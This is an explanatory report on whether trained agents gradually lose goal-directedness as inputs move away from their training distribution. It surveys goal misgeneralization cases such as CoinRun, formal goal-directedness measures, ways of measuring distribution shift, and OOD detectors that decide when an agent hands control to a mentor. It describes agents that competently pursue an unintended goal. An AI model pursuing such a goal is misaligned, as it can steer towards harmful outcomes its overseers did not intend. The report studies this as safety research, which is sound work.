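# Gradual loss of goal-directedness as inputs move away from the training distribution

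## What does it mean for an agent to become less purposeful as inputs grow more novel?

Gradual loss of goal-directedness is a possible failure of trained AI agents in which an agent's behaviour becomes steadily less organised towards any goal as its inputs grow less like those it learned from. AI safety researchers usually recognise two other failures in unfamiliar situations. An agent can lose its skills, or it can keep them and use them to pursue a goal that nobody intended. An agent that gradually loses goal-directedness would still tend towards its original goal, but less and less.

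The idea has no settled name, so this report calls it "gradual fading." Most of the evidence comes from research on other topics, such as robustness or the formal definition of agency. No published study appears to have measured a trained agent's goal-directedness at increasing distances from its training data. The cases for and against fading therefore rest largely on inference.

### One agent in a changing maze

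Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to steer a grey circle through computer-generated eight-by-eight mazes towards an object such as a red cross. At each step, the network receives a picture of the maze and assigns a probability to each of four moves. This mapping from pictures to probabilities is the agent's *policy*. Reaching the cross gives a *reward* of +1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives −0.1, and the episode ends after 200 steps if the agent has not reached the cross. The *return* is the total reward for an episode. An agent that reaches the cross on its eighth move gets 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and one that wanders for all 200 steps gets −20. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the return, in this case over three million steps.

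The *training distribution* is the range of mazes, with their frequencies, in which that adjustment takes place. It includes small mazes with a red cross in them. A maze with two objects in it, or with thirty squares to a side, is *out-of-distribution* (OOD), meaning that such inputs were rare or absent in training. Some OOD inputs are further from the training distribution than others. A maze with twelve squares to a side is presumably a smaller departure than one with thirty, though measuring the distance is a separate problem.

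Suppose someone now enlarges the maze bit by bit. The agent may still take a short route to the cross at every size. It may go just as directly to somewhere else, such as the top right corner, if the crosses in training were mostly there. It may break down as soon as the maze changes and bump against one wall for 200 steps. Or it may keep heading for the cross but waste more and more steps. In this last case, its *efficiency*, the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route it took, might be 0.8 in a slightly larger maze, 0.5 in a larger one and 0.2 in one larger still, until its path is hard to tell from a random walk.

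Detecting a gradual loss of goal-directedness requires testing an agent in a series of increasingly unfamiliar mazes. A single test in a large maze can reveal that an agent has stopped in the wrong corner. But if an agent scores 0.5 in a single test, its score might be declining gradually, might have dropped slightly all at once, or might have been 0.5 even in familiar mazes.

### Skills that survive and goals that do not

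*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note, is an early statement of the distinction between losing skill and pursuing the wrong goal. It objects to treating robustness as a single quantity, the degree to which a system keeps working away from its training data, and proposes two axes instead, "something like" capabilities and alignment. A system breaks if its capabilities do not carry over to new inputs, but if they do and its objective does not, it competently achieves the wrong thing. Both failures produce low scores on the intended task, so a single performance scale cannot distinguish them. Separating the axes also shows that more robustness is not always desirable, since for some systems, Mikulik remarked, one might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

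A plane has intermediate points, so this picture allows for gradual decline, but Mikulik conceded that neither axis has an obvious grounding in anything measurable. A commenter under the post suggested measuring capability by inferring the reward that the agent's OOD behaviour seems to serve, then counting the training steps a fresh system needs to do equally well by that reward. An agent that had lost much of its goal-directedness would score low, because a fresh system would match its poor performance after little training.

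Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied this distinction experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known case is CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates each level. The agent starts at the left and dodges enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It could still jump and dodge competently, but the goal it had learned was more like moving right than getting the coin.

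This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues a goal other than the intended one under a distribution shift. In a *capability failure* in the same game, the agent dies or gets stuck and so reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level.

"Moving right" was at first only a guess at the agent's goal, since an agent trying to touch the end wall would have behaved the same way. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and carried on through it every time. However, the critic (the part of the network that estimates future reward) gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so the network's value estimates and its behaviour pointed to different goals.

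*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes both failures in a single agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in a set order by following a partner that knew the order. When paired with a partner that took the spheres in a wrong order, it kept following and collecting penalties, although it could see them. When its view was flipped upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Getting stuck lowered its score far less than following the wrong partner did, because idle or random behaviour in that world usually earns 0 or 1.

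Fading matters for AI safety because of the same contrast. Langosco and colleagues point out that a capable agent with a wrong goal can steer towards arbitrarily bad situations, whereas an incompetent one only causes accidents. If agents reliably become aimless as inputs move away from the training distribution, they can capably pursue a wrong goal only within a limited range of inputs; otherwise, there is no such limit.

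### Agent or device

Langosco and colleagues borrowed a formal test of whether a policy is goal-directed from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The test compares two models for predicting a system's behaviour, such as its path through a maze. The *device* model treats the system as a table of reactions such as "wall ahead, turn right", while the *agent* model treats it as having a goal and mostly taking good steps towards it. The device model assigns the observed path τ a probability p_dev(τ), averaged over many possible tables, and the agent model assigns it a probability p_agt(τ), averaged over many possible goals. Langosco and colleagues say that a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over the paths it takes there. If the reward is low and the inequality is reversed, they count the case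 as a capability failure.

The inequality creates the two classes, but the quantities on either side of it vary continuously. Orseau and colleagues report the probability that a system is an agent, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Their agent model also averages over every level of noise, from no errors to nothing but errors, so a system that pursues a goal inefficiently can still count as an agent. In their grid, a 66-step route counted as an agent's even though 36 steps would have been enough, an efficiency of about 0.55.

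So an agent could lose nearly half its efficiency without changing class. Somewhere further out, as the wandering grows, the inequality flips and the same agent becomes a capability failure. An experimenter who wrote down only the class at each distance would see competence and then sudden breakdown, even if the decline had been perfectly smooth. (The word "low" in the definition brings in a second threshold, which the definition leaves open.)

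Capability failures are not uniform either. Langosco and colleagues represented them with a path on which the agent moves at random until it happens to cross one remembered route, then follows that route straight to the goal. On that last stretch, the agent is as purposeful as it ever was in training.

Other definitions leave even less room for a half-purposeful agent. Shah and colleagues require that the model perform some other task well in the new setting and still be capable of the intended one, meaning that a better prompt or a little further training would get it to do the intended task. They expressly exclude models that break or act randomly. Suppose an agent has become less purposeful, but a little tuning would restore it. This is not a capability failure, because the agent still has the capability, and it is not goal misgeneralization, because the agent performs no task well.

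In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) go further and require the agent's policy to be *optimal* for some other objective on the new distributions. Read literally, their definition of goal misgeneralization excludes an agent that pursues a wrong goal at 90 per cent effectiveness. They needed the definition for a proof about whether training can guarantee honest answers, where the idealisation probably does little harm, but it would be poorly suited to identifying agents whose pursuit of a goal gradually weakens.

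### Fading as a falling number

A standard model of imperfect choice makes fading testable. Fix a goal. In each situation *s*, every available action *a* then has a value Q(*s*, *a*), roughly the return the agent can expect after taking it. The policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(*b* × value):

P(*a* | *s*) = exp(*b* Q(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(*b* Q(*s*, *a*′)), where the sum runs over all available actions *a*′.

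The number *b* sets how much the values of the actions affect the agent's choice. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) calls it the rationality parameter and writes it as β. At *b* = 0 every action is equally likely, and as *b* grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. Suppose a junction has two exits, and the correct one is worth one unit more than the other. An agent with *b* = 4 chooses correctly 98 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for *b* = 2, 73 per cent for *b* = 1 and 50 per cent for *b* = 0. Over ten such junctions, the chance of making no mistakes is 83 per cent for *b* = 4, 28 per cent for *b* = 2 and 4 per cent for *b* = 1. A gradual decline in *b* can therefore look like a collapse to someone who counts only perfect runs.

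Gradual fading is then the claim that *b* falls smoothly as the shift grows, while the action values still describe one goal. A fairly sharp prediction follows. Under the formula, the logarithm of the odds between two actions is

log [P(*a* | *s*) / P(*a*′ | *s*)] = *b* × [Q(*s*, *a*) − Q(*s*, *a*′)].

If only *b* changes, these log-odds should shrink by the same factor at every junction. Serious mistakes should stay rarer than minor ones as *b* falls, until they become equally common at *b* = 0. A drop in *b* alone therefore doesn't explain an agent that keeps to efficient routes but starts walking off cliffs.

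Doubling all the values in the formula and halving *b* gives exactly the same policy, as MacDermott and colleagues note, so a fall in *b* is meaningful only if the units of value are fixed, for instance by making the cross worth 1 in every maze. A network in which all differences of value shrink towards zero behaves just like one in which *b* falls. In a task of many steps, the value of a move also depends on the moves that come after it. A path beside a cliff, for example, is worth less to an agent that is going to stumble. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recompute the values for each level of noise. So the goal stays fixed under fading, but the whole table of values does not, and the prediction about log-odds holds exactly only for a single choice.

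If an agent's goal changes, the values belong to another goal, but *b* may be as high as ever, as it seems to have been in CoinRun. The goal can also change by degrees. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were worth collecting, and then ran it for 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though not as much as it could have, so they place its goal in the middle of a spectrum. The distribution shift can also vary by degrees. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a shift by the share of levels on which the true goal and its proxy conflict, not by how unusual the levels are. A smooth decline in return may therefore come from a partial change of goal or from more frequent conflict between goals, without the agent becoming less purposeful.

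When an agent loses skill, its values become wrong. It might mistake a wall for a corridor and turn into it with full confidence. Its *b* is high, but its values no longer fit the maze it is in. The upside-down agent of Shah and colleagues may be an example. An agent choosing at random would drift about, so one that stays stuck in one place is more likely repeating the same bad move. This interpretation rests on one illustration, not a measurement.

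Brown and Young came close to testing whether one set of values survives in unfamiliar surroundings. They took 108 agents whose training had given them no guidance on how to choose between two objects, and put them in mazes with every possible pair from 24 objects, for a hundred episodes per pair. For each agent, they gave every object a score and modelled the probability of preferring one object to another as a logistic function of the difference between their scores. This is the formula above for two actions, with *b* absorbed into the scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, though Brown and Young write that one might naively expect erratic behaviour.

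That is good evidence of a stable order of preference, and it counts against the idea that any novelty at all makes an agent aimless. But it is little evidence about *b*. The score counts a preference of 55 to 45 and a preference of 99 to 1 as the same success, so an agent could become much less purposeful without lowering it. The more relevant outcome would be the episodes that ended after 200 steps without the agent reaching either object. Brown and Young recorded those too, but the 89.73 per cent figure does not separate near pairs from far ones.

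### When lost skill passes for fading

Observing an agent shows, at best, how often it takes each action in each situation, and these frequencies can't prove that its goal-directedness has faded. For any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, setting Q̂(*s*, *a*) = log P(*a* | *s*) and *b* = 1 makes the formula return exactly that policy. Any faded agent can therefore also be described as one whose *b* stayed constant while its values went wrong. The fading description is preferable only if it is simpler, with one goal and a falling *b* explaining behaviour that would otherwise need a new table of values at each distance from the training distribution.

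Commenters on *2-D Robustness* ran into the same difficulty. One explained, citing a paper by Armstrong and Mindermann, that if you assume a bad planner is good, you will infer from its output a reward function it never had. Another asked why two axes should be better than one if behaviour does not divide into a planner and a goal. The reply was that only the naive division fails. Separating planner from goal requires extra assumptions, and people often have extra information. They can tell incompetence from ill will in one another, and they can experiment on a model by prompting it or training it further.

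Some errors fall on both of the dimensions that Langosco and colleagues separate. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with agents that propose targets for themselves and then work towards them. Judging whether a target is within reach takes skill, and a misjudgement also makes the agent more likely to favour a bad target.

An average error rate doesn't show whether an agent acts randomly or makes consistent mistakes, but repeated trials in the same situation could. Suppose one agent has a one-in-five chance of taking a wrong turn each time it reaches a junction, while another always makes the same choice at a given junction but misreads one junction in five. Over a thousand mazes, counting only the first visit to each junction, the two go wrong equally often. If each is put back at the same junction fifty times, the random agent errs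 about ten times, while the consistent one errs either never or every time. An experimenter with access to the network can skip the repetition and read the probabilities of its actions directly.

A harder case is a network that spreads its probability over several moves because it no longer represents clearly where the cross is in the maze. If the spread follows the differences in value, the formula counts this as fading. On Mikulik's axes it would more naturally count as lost capability, and it isn't obvious that anything beyond the choice of description makes one classification correct.

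In Shah and colleagues' tuning test, a quick recovery would show that the skill was within easy reach, but it would not distinguish a low *b* from an easily corrected misreading. The other natural approach is to look inside the network for its action values, but a network's internal estimates may not match its behaviour. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates favoured the wall, yet the agent ran straight through it.

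## How is distance from the training distribution measured?

Testing for gradual fading means plotting some measure of goal-directedness against *shift size*, the distance of the test inputs from the training distribution on a stated scale. This plot is called a *degradation curve*, as are plots of return or any other measure of performance against shift size. Shift size has no agreed unit. Researchers have used environment settings, statistical distances between distributions, distances between a network's internal features, and how well a classifier tells test data from training data. The same shift can be large on one of these scales and zero on another.

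### Settings of the environment

The simplest scale is a setting the experimenter controls, such as the friction of a floor, the noise in a camera image or the width of a maze in squares. It requires only an adjustable simulator, and others can easily reproduce it.

We can measure a setting's distance from training only if we know what range the training covered. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024), a paper on choosing training levels for game-playing agents, treats each level as a draw from a probability distribution over settings. A maze with twelve squares to a side is then out of distribution for an agent trained only on mazes of eight, but in distribution for one trained on every size from five to twenty-five.

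Distance along a setting can be a poor guide to behaviour even when the training range is known. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with more varied coin positions. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level collected them anywhere in the level, while an agent trained with the coin always at the far end still ran past it when it was elsewhere. A coin halfway along is 30 per cent of the level's length from the first agent's training range and 50 per cent from the second agent's single training position. This difference in distance is modest, but the first agent collects the coin and the second ignores it.

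Settings also change different parts of the agent's situation. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of one step of interaction as a product:

p(*s*, *o*, *a*, *s*′, *r*) = p(*s*) p(*o* | *s*) p(*a* | *s*, *o*) p(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) p(*r* | *s*, *a*, *s*′)

Here *s* is the state of the environment, *o* what the agent observes, *a* its action, *s*′ the next state and *r* the reward. They classify a shift by the factor that changes:

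- An *initial-state* shift changes how episodes begin, including the layout, so a larger maze belongs here.
- An *observation* shift changes what the agent receives from the same state, as when someone tilts the camera.
- A *dynamics* shift changes what the same action leads to, as when a move sometimes slides the agent two squares.
- A *reward* shift changes the payment for the same step.
- A *policy-implementation* shift changes how the network runs, for instance at lower numerical precision.

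If an agent has finished learning and its network doesn't receive the reward as an input, a shift in the reward doesn't change its behavior, even if its return falls. A plot of return against the size of the reward shift therefore isn't evidence that the agent is gradually losing goal-directedness.

Many benchmarks label their test conditions "easy", "medium" and "hard". Wibowo and colleagues warn that these labels are specific to each environment and don't define a common degree of shift. Numerical settings have the same problem. In one benchmark that they review, experimenters added random noise with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.15 to a simulated robot's observations and, separately, to its actions, but the same standard deviation may not disturb both equally. Shifts within one category can also be hard to compare. In a driving simulator, bad weather and unfamiliar road layouts both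 count as initial-state shifts, but there is no obvious way to tell whether dim light is a larger shift than a roundabout.

### Distances between distributions

A statistical distance compares two probability distributions directly, whatever setting produced them. The *total variation* distance between a training distribution P and a test distribution Q is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(*x*) − Q(*x*)|, where the sum runs over all possible inputs *x*.

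It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no input can occur under both. The *Wasserstein* distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. To calculate it, someone must first choose how to measure the distance between any two inputs.

If an agent trained only on mazes with eight squares to a side, the total variation distance is 1 for test mazes with either twelve or thirty squares to a side, because neither size occurred in training. If the distance between two mazes is the difference in their side lengths, the Wasserstein distance is 4 for the smaller test mazes and 22 for the larger ones. It ranks the shifts correctly only because the experimenter already knew that size was what mattered. If the distance were computed from raw pixels, repainting the walls would probably count as a bigger change than removing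 the cross.

Both distances are also hard to estimate from pictures. Two batches of mazes from the same generator may have no pictures in common, in which case a naive calculation of total variation from the samples would give 1, even though the true distance is 0.

The experimenter must also choose which distributions to compare. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows its true side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera shows a mirror image. The agent observes "left" 70 per cent of the time in both conditions, so the total variation distance between the two distributions of observations is 0. The distance between the distributions of starting positions is 0.4. The distance between the joint distributions of position and picture is 1, because the picture always matched the position before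 the change and never does afterwards.

Comparing the states an agent visits during training and testing raises another difficulty, because those states depend partly on the agent's own behaviour. An agent that starts to wander will reach more unusual states, so its loss of goal-directedness would increase the measured shift. The two axes of the degradation curve would then no longer be independent. Measuring the shift on starting states, or on the states that a fixed policy visits, avoids this.

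### Distances inside the network

Only some differences between pictures affect a network's behaviour. One way to account for this is to compare the *features* of a test input, meaning the activity it produces in one layer of the network, with those of the training inputs. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far the features are from the training average in units of the usual variation in each direction, so a small change in something that rarely varied in training adds a lot to the distance. Deep SVDD trains a separate network to map training inputs into a small sphere, and measures a test input's novelty by how far from the centre it is mapped. It can take either features or raw pictures.

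Measuring a feature distance requires access to the network, and the result is specific to that network, so two agents may give different distances for the same maze. Features can also carry a lot of irrelevant detail. Garcin and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels per game in a suite of 16 games, then fitted a simple classifier to the features of one layer. It identified which level the agent was in with 49 per cent accuracy, compared with 0.5 per cent for guessing. A new level could therefore lie far from all the old ones in feature space because of details irrelevant to the task. It could also lie close to them despite a relevant difference, if the network has no feature for what changed.

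### A classifier that separates test data from training data

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network's outputs approach a constant as its inputs become less familiar. They needed a scale that would work for datasets as different as blurred faces, sketches and product reviews. Their *OOD score* measures how easily a classifier can separate test inputs from training inputs. For images, they passed equal numbers from each set through a standard image-recognition network and fitted a linear classifier to the resulting features. The score is the probability the classifier gives that a test image came from the test set, averaged over the test images. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly.

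The experimenter doesn't have to specify what changed, which is the method's great convenience. The drawback is that the scale runs out. If an input *x* has probability p(*x*) under the training distribution and q(*x*) under the test distribution, an ideal classifier outputs

q(*x*) / [p(*x*) + q(*x*)].

The OOD score is 1 wherever p(*x*) = 0, however far *x* is from the training data. For an agent trained on mazes of eight squares, mazes of twelve, thirty and a thousand squares all score 1. The score therefore can't rank shifts that are all perfectly separable from the training data. Kang and colleagues used a deliberately weak classifier, so the score reaches 1 only at larger shifts, but it then depends on how weak the classifier is.

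The score can also be high when the test inputs are familiar to the agent. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a test set containing only one sort of training example will look very different from the training set as a whole. Suppose the cross is in the top right corner in a tenth of the training mazes and in all of the test mazes, and the two sets are otherwise alike. On every test maze, p(*x*) is a tenth of q(*x*), so an ideal classifier gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, even though the agent met such mazes throughout its training.

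### Would a detector notice the moved coin?

An *OOD detector* adds a threshold to a distance scale and raises an alarm when an input crosses it. Such an alarm would be very valuable if the scale were good enough. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes a proof that an agent can do nearly as well as a mentor, while asking for help less and less often, if it asks whenever its current situation is too far from all its earlier ones. The proof assumes that knowledge transfers less reliably between situations as they become less similar. It also assumes that the agent can calculate similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic.

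Many practical methods use the agent's uncertainty to measure distance instead. *When to ASK* (2026) proposes using a language model to guide game-playing agents through unfamiliar states. It assumes that agents are highly uncertain in those states and may act randomly, which is hard to apply to CoinRun.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one agent with the coin always on the far right and another, the mentor, with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins and let it request an action from the mentor at any step. Five of their methods triggered a request when the agent's action probabilities indicated uncertainty, for instance when its most likely action had an unusually low probability. Two others applied Deep SVDD to either the image or the agent's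 features. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from values seen in training and compared the methods at equal request rates.

All of these methods did better than never asking for help, but the agent rarely asked at the coin. With the methods based on action probabilities, it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin. Asking at random, with a fixed probability at each step, clearly beat the action-probability methods and roughly equalled Deep SVDD.

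To see how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels themselves to decide when the mentor should act. One received the picture, and called on the mentor 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's features, and called on the mentor 6.1 per cent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 per cent when it was absent. Trinh and colleagues infer that the features don't represent the coin at all. This is plausible but not proven, because the features-only controller had learned to call on the mentor near ledges. That worked very well, so training might not have taught it to use a faint trace of the coin even if the features contained one.

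Plaut also reports a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the mentor keeps control until the end of the level. Two simple rules did best, asking when the highest action probability is low and asking at random on each step. Deep SVDD and a detector built from an ensemble of networks did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to ask. Asking at random on each step works because the longer an agent goes without finishing, the more likely it is to have asked. Plaut points out that this succeeds only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If reaching the wrong goal were itself harmful, the request could come too late.

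The difficulty extends beyond one game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control, in 19 environments whose shifts included larger mazes, harder game levels and new block colours. No method came first in more than three environments, and handing over control at random again performed surprisingly well. Methods based on action probabilities significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten of the 19. For language models, a project listed by MATS, an AI safety fellowship programme, took a model that screens for unsafe behaviour and added detectors based on Mahalanobis distance and on how improbable the text is. The share of unsafe cases caught rose from 39 to 45 per cent.

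These results complicate the hope that a gradual loss of goal-directedness would limit the damage from a wrong goal. If moving the coin barely changes an agent's features, then the input is still close to the training distribution as measured by those features, and the agent's continued competence isn't evidence against fading at larger distances. But the shifts that make a wrong goal lead to different behavior from the intended one may be too small to make the agent less goal-directed.

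### Novel mazes and hard mazes

Rotating a maze by ninety degrees changes the image but not the length of any route or the number of junctions, so the maze may be new to the network without being harder. A larger maze is usually both new and harder, and the two effects are easy to confuse. The agent with *b* = 4 usually gets through ten junctions without a mistake but gets through forty in only 48 per cent of attempts, even though its goal-directedness does not change.

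A second agent trained on the test mazes can help separate the effect of size from the effect of novelty. If its efficiency also drops in mazes of thirty squares, size must account for some of the first agent's decline, and the gap between the agents is a better estimate of the effect of novelty. Danesh and colleagues trained mentors on the test conditions in their mazes and video games, and these mentors could serve as a rough standard for comparison. In CoinRun, both of Trinh and colleagues' controllers, which combined the mentor's actions with the other agent's, outperformed the mentor on the kind of level it had trained on, so the mentor's score was not the best possible.

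A cleaner experiment would change only the maze's appearance while holding difficulty fixed, then keep the appearance fixed and test longer and shorter routes within the training range.

### One decline on three axes

Suppose an agent scores 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on some measure of goal-directedness as the noise in its observations rises from 1 to 1,000. The out-of-distribution (OOD) scores in this table are invented, but they level off as described above.

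| Noise level | Logarithm of noise | Share of the raw range covered | OOD score | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.9% | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2 | 9.9% | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.4 |

On a logarithmic axis, the points form a straight line, with goal-directedness falling by 0.2 for every tenfold increase in noise. On a linear axis, two thirds of the total loss occurs in the first tenth of the range, and the decline is shallow after that. Against the OOD score, the curve ends in a vertical drop because the last two points have the same score. A reader could conclude that goal-directedness fades steadily, collapses early or collapses late, depending on which plot the experimenter published.

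The shape of a degradation curve therefore depends on the chosen scale, so saying that an agent fades "steadily" or that its decline "levels off" has no definite meaning unless the axis is specified. The claim that goal-directedness falls continuously depends less on the scale. Smoothly stretching or compressing the axis can't create or remove a jump, as long as the scale gives different shifts different values, which the OOD score stops doing at 1. But four points can't establish continuity on any axis, because this agent's score might stay at 0.8 until the noise reaches 99 and then drop abruptly to 0.6.

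## How is goal-directedness measured at each distance?

A degradation curve plots a score for how goal-directed an agent is at each shift size. Some scores compare the agent's results or actions with the best possible ones, while others measure how well a goal predicts the agent's actions. These two kinds of score require the experimenter to know different things, and the same agent can appear to lose goal-directedness gradually on one score and abruptly on another.

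### Results compared with the best possible

Raw returns from different mazes aren't comparable, because even a perfect agent takes more steps in a larger maze and so earns less. *Normalised return* corrects for this by placing the agent between a random policy and an optimal one:

normalised return = (E[R_agent] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_optimal] − E[R_random])

Each E[R] is a policy's average return in the test environment. An optimal agent scores 1, a random one scores 0, and one that does worse than random scores below 0. The experimenter needs the reward function and all three averages at every shift size. A program can compute the optimal policy for a small maze, but a video game usually requires a stand-in, such as the CoinRun mentor. An agent that outperforms the stand-in scores above 1.

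How far the score falls depends on the reward scheme. Suppose the shortest route through a large maze has 40 steps and a random policy almost always runs out of time. Under Brown and Young's rewards, the optimal return is 1 − 3.9 = −2.9, and the random return is about −20. An agent that takes 80 steps gets 1 − 7.9 = −6.9, so its normalised return is 13.1/17.1, or 0.77, even though it takes twice as many steps as it needs.

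A more serious weakness is that normalised return measures progress only towards the rewarded goal. Shah and colleagues' sphere-collecting agent would therefore score lower when skilfully following the wrong partner than when stuck and doing almost nothing.

Efficiency requires a map and a known destination but no reward function. It has no value for an agent that never arrives. *Success weighted by path length* (SPL), a common score in robot navigation, counts those episodes as zero:

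SPL = (1/n) Σ Sᵢ ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

The sum runs over *n* episodes. For episode *i*, Sᵢ is 1 if the agent arrived and 0 if it didn't, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the length of the agent's route. Because the score is an average, an agent that always arrives by a route twice as long as necessary scores 0.5, the same as an agent that takes the shortest route in half its episodes and never arrives in the others.

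An aimless agent's efficiency also varies with the length of the shortest route. An agent that starts at the closed end of a corridor and steps forwards or backwards at random needs 100 steps on average to reach a cross 10 squares away, and 1,600 to reach one 40 squares away. The shortest route is a tenth of the average random route in the first case and a fortieth in the second, so the agent would seem to have got worse even though it was equally aimless in both.

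Efficiency also depends on how far each mistake sets the agent back, even when its precision stays the same. If an agent steps forwards 88 per cent of the time and backwards otherwise, it gains 0.76 squares per step on average, so its efficiency in a long corridor is about 0.76. If its mistakes only bump it into a side wall, its efficiency is 0.88.

### Moves compared with the best possible

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, scored every move of a language model that walked through grids with the whole map in view. Their simplest score is the share of its moves that were optimal:

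share of optimal actions = (1/T) Σ 1[*a*ₜ ∈ A*(*s*ₜ)]

T is the number of steps, A*(*s*ₜ) is the set of best moves in situation *s*ₜ, and the term in brackets is 1 if the agent's move is in that set and 0 otherwise. The experimenter needs to know the best moves in every situation the agent reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.

The share of right moves expected from chance depends on the layout. In an open room, two of the four moves usually bring an agent closer to a goal diagonally across from it, so a random agent is right about half the time. In a winding corridor, only one move is right, so a random agent is right 25 per cent of the time. Adding walls to a grid would therefore lower a random agent's score, so the experimenter should also measure the random share at each shift size.

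This score treats every move as right or wrong, whatever probability the agent gave it. Arghal and colleagues also compare the agent's policy P with an optimal policy Q by means of the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

JSD(P, Q) = H(½P + ½Q) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

H is *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability: H(P) = −Σ P(*a*) log P(*a*). It is 0 when one move is certain and highest when all moves are equally likely. The divergence is 0 if the policies are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 if they have no moves in common.

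Divergence can be misleading when several moves are equally good, because Arghal and colleagues' optimal policy divides its probability evenly among them. An agent that always picks the same one of two equally good moves wastes no steps, yet its divergence is 0.31. When one move is correct and three are wrong, an agent that makes the correct move 70 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the wrong ones has a divergence of only 0.17.

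Calculating the divergence also requires the agent's probabilities. A language model that reasons before it answers has usually chosen a move before naming it, so Arghal and colleagues found the probability of the final word uninformative. They estimated these probabilities by counting how often the model made each move over ten runs of each grid. If the model visited a square only once, this method assigns a probability of 1 to the move it made there, however uncertain the choice was. They also ended each run after 1.5 times the optimal number of steps. This limit prevents endless pacing back and forth, but no successful run can have an efficiency below 0.67, and a run that needed more steps to reach the goal would count only as a failure.

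### How well does a goal predict the agent?

MacDermott and colleagues propose *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which measures how much assuming that an agent has a goal improves predictions of its behaviour.

To calculate it, the experimenter first posits a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The next step is to construct a family of policies that pursue U with varying precision. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, the family contains the most random policy that achieves it, so the model assumes as little as possible about the agent beyond its level of success. In tasks where the next state depends only on the present state and action, these are the policies from the formula with exp(*b* × value), one for each *b*. Call them π_b. The last step is to find the *b* that best predicts the agent's actions and to subtract the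 score of a uniform guess:

MEG_U(π) = max over *b* of E_π[Σₜ (log π_b(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) − log(1/*k*))]

Here *k* is the number of available actions, and E_π is an average over episodes of the agent's own policy π. All logarithms here and below are natural. The experimenter needs either the agent's policy or a set of recorded episodes, and must also be able to try other policies in the environment.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a mouse that chooses between left and right and moves towards a piece of cheese 80 per cent of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best-fitting policy also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which requires *b* = log 2. Its average log-probability for the mouse's moves is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a policy that chooses at random, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score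 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

Because the experimenter fits *b* separately for each utility function, the units of value don't affect the score. MEG is zero for a random policy and for any goal that the agent can't influence. It doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, so a mouse that always fled from the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative when the agent does worse than random.

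The maximum possible MEG grows with the number of decisions. With four options per move, it is 10 × log 4, or about 13.9, for ten moves and twice that for twenty. Even an optimal agent falls short of the maximum if several moves are equally good. To compare scores across mazes of different sizes, it therefore seems best to divide an agent's MEG by that of an optimal policy in the same maze.

When the utility function is known, MEG within a single environment is a nonlinear rescaling of the agent's average utility. MacDermott and colleagues show that as *b* changes, the prediction score changes at a rate equal to the agent's average utility minus that of π_b. At *b* = 0 the prediction is a uniform guess, and every agent scores zero. Two agents with the same average utility in the same environment therefore have the same score at every *b*, and hence the same MEG. This means MEG can't distinguish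 an agent that makes the same mistake every time from one whose mistakes are random, if the mistakes lower average utility by the same amount.

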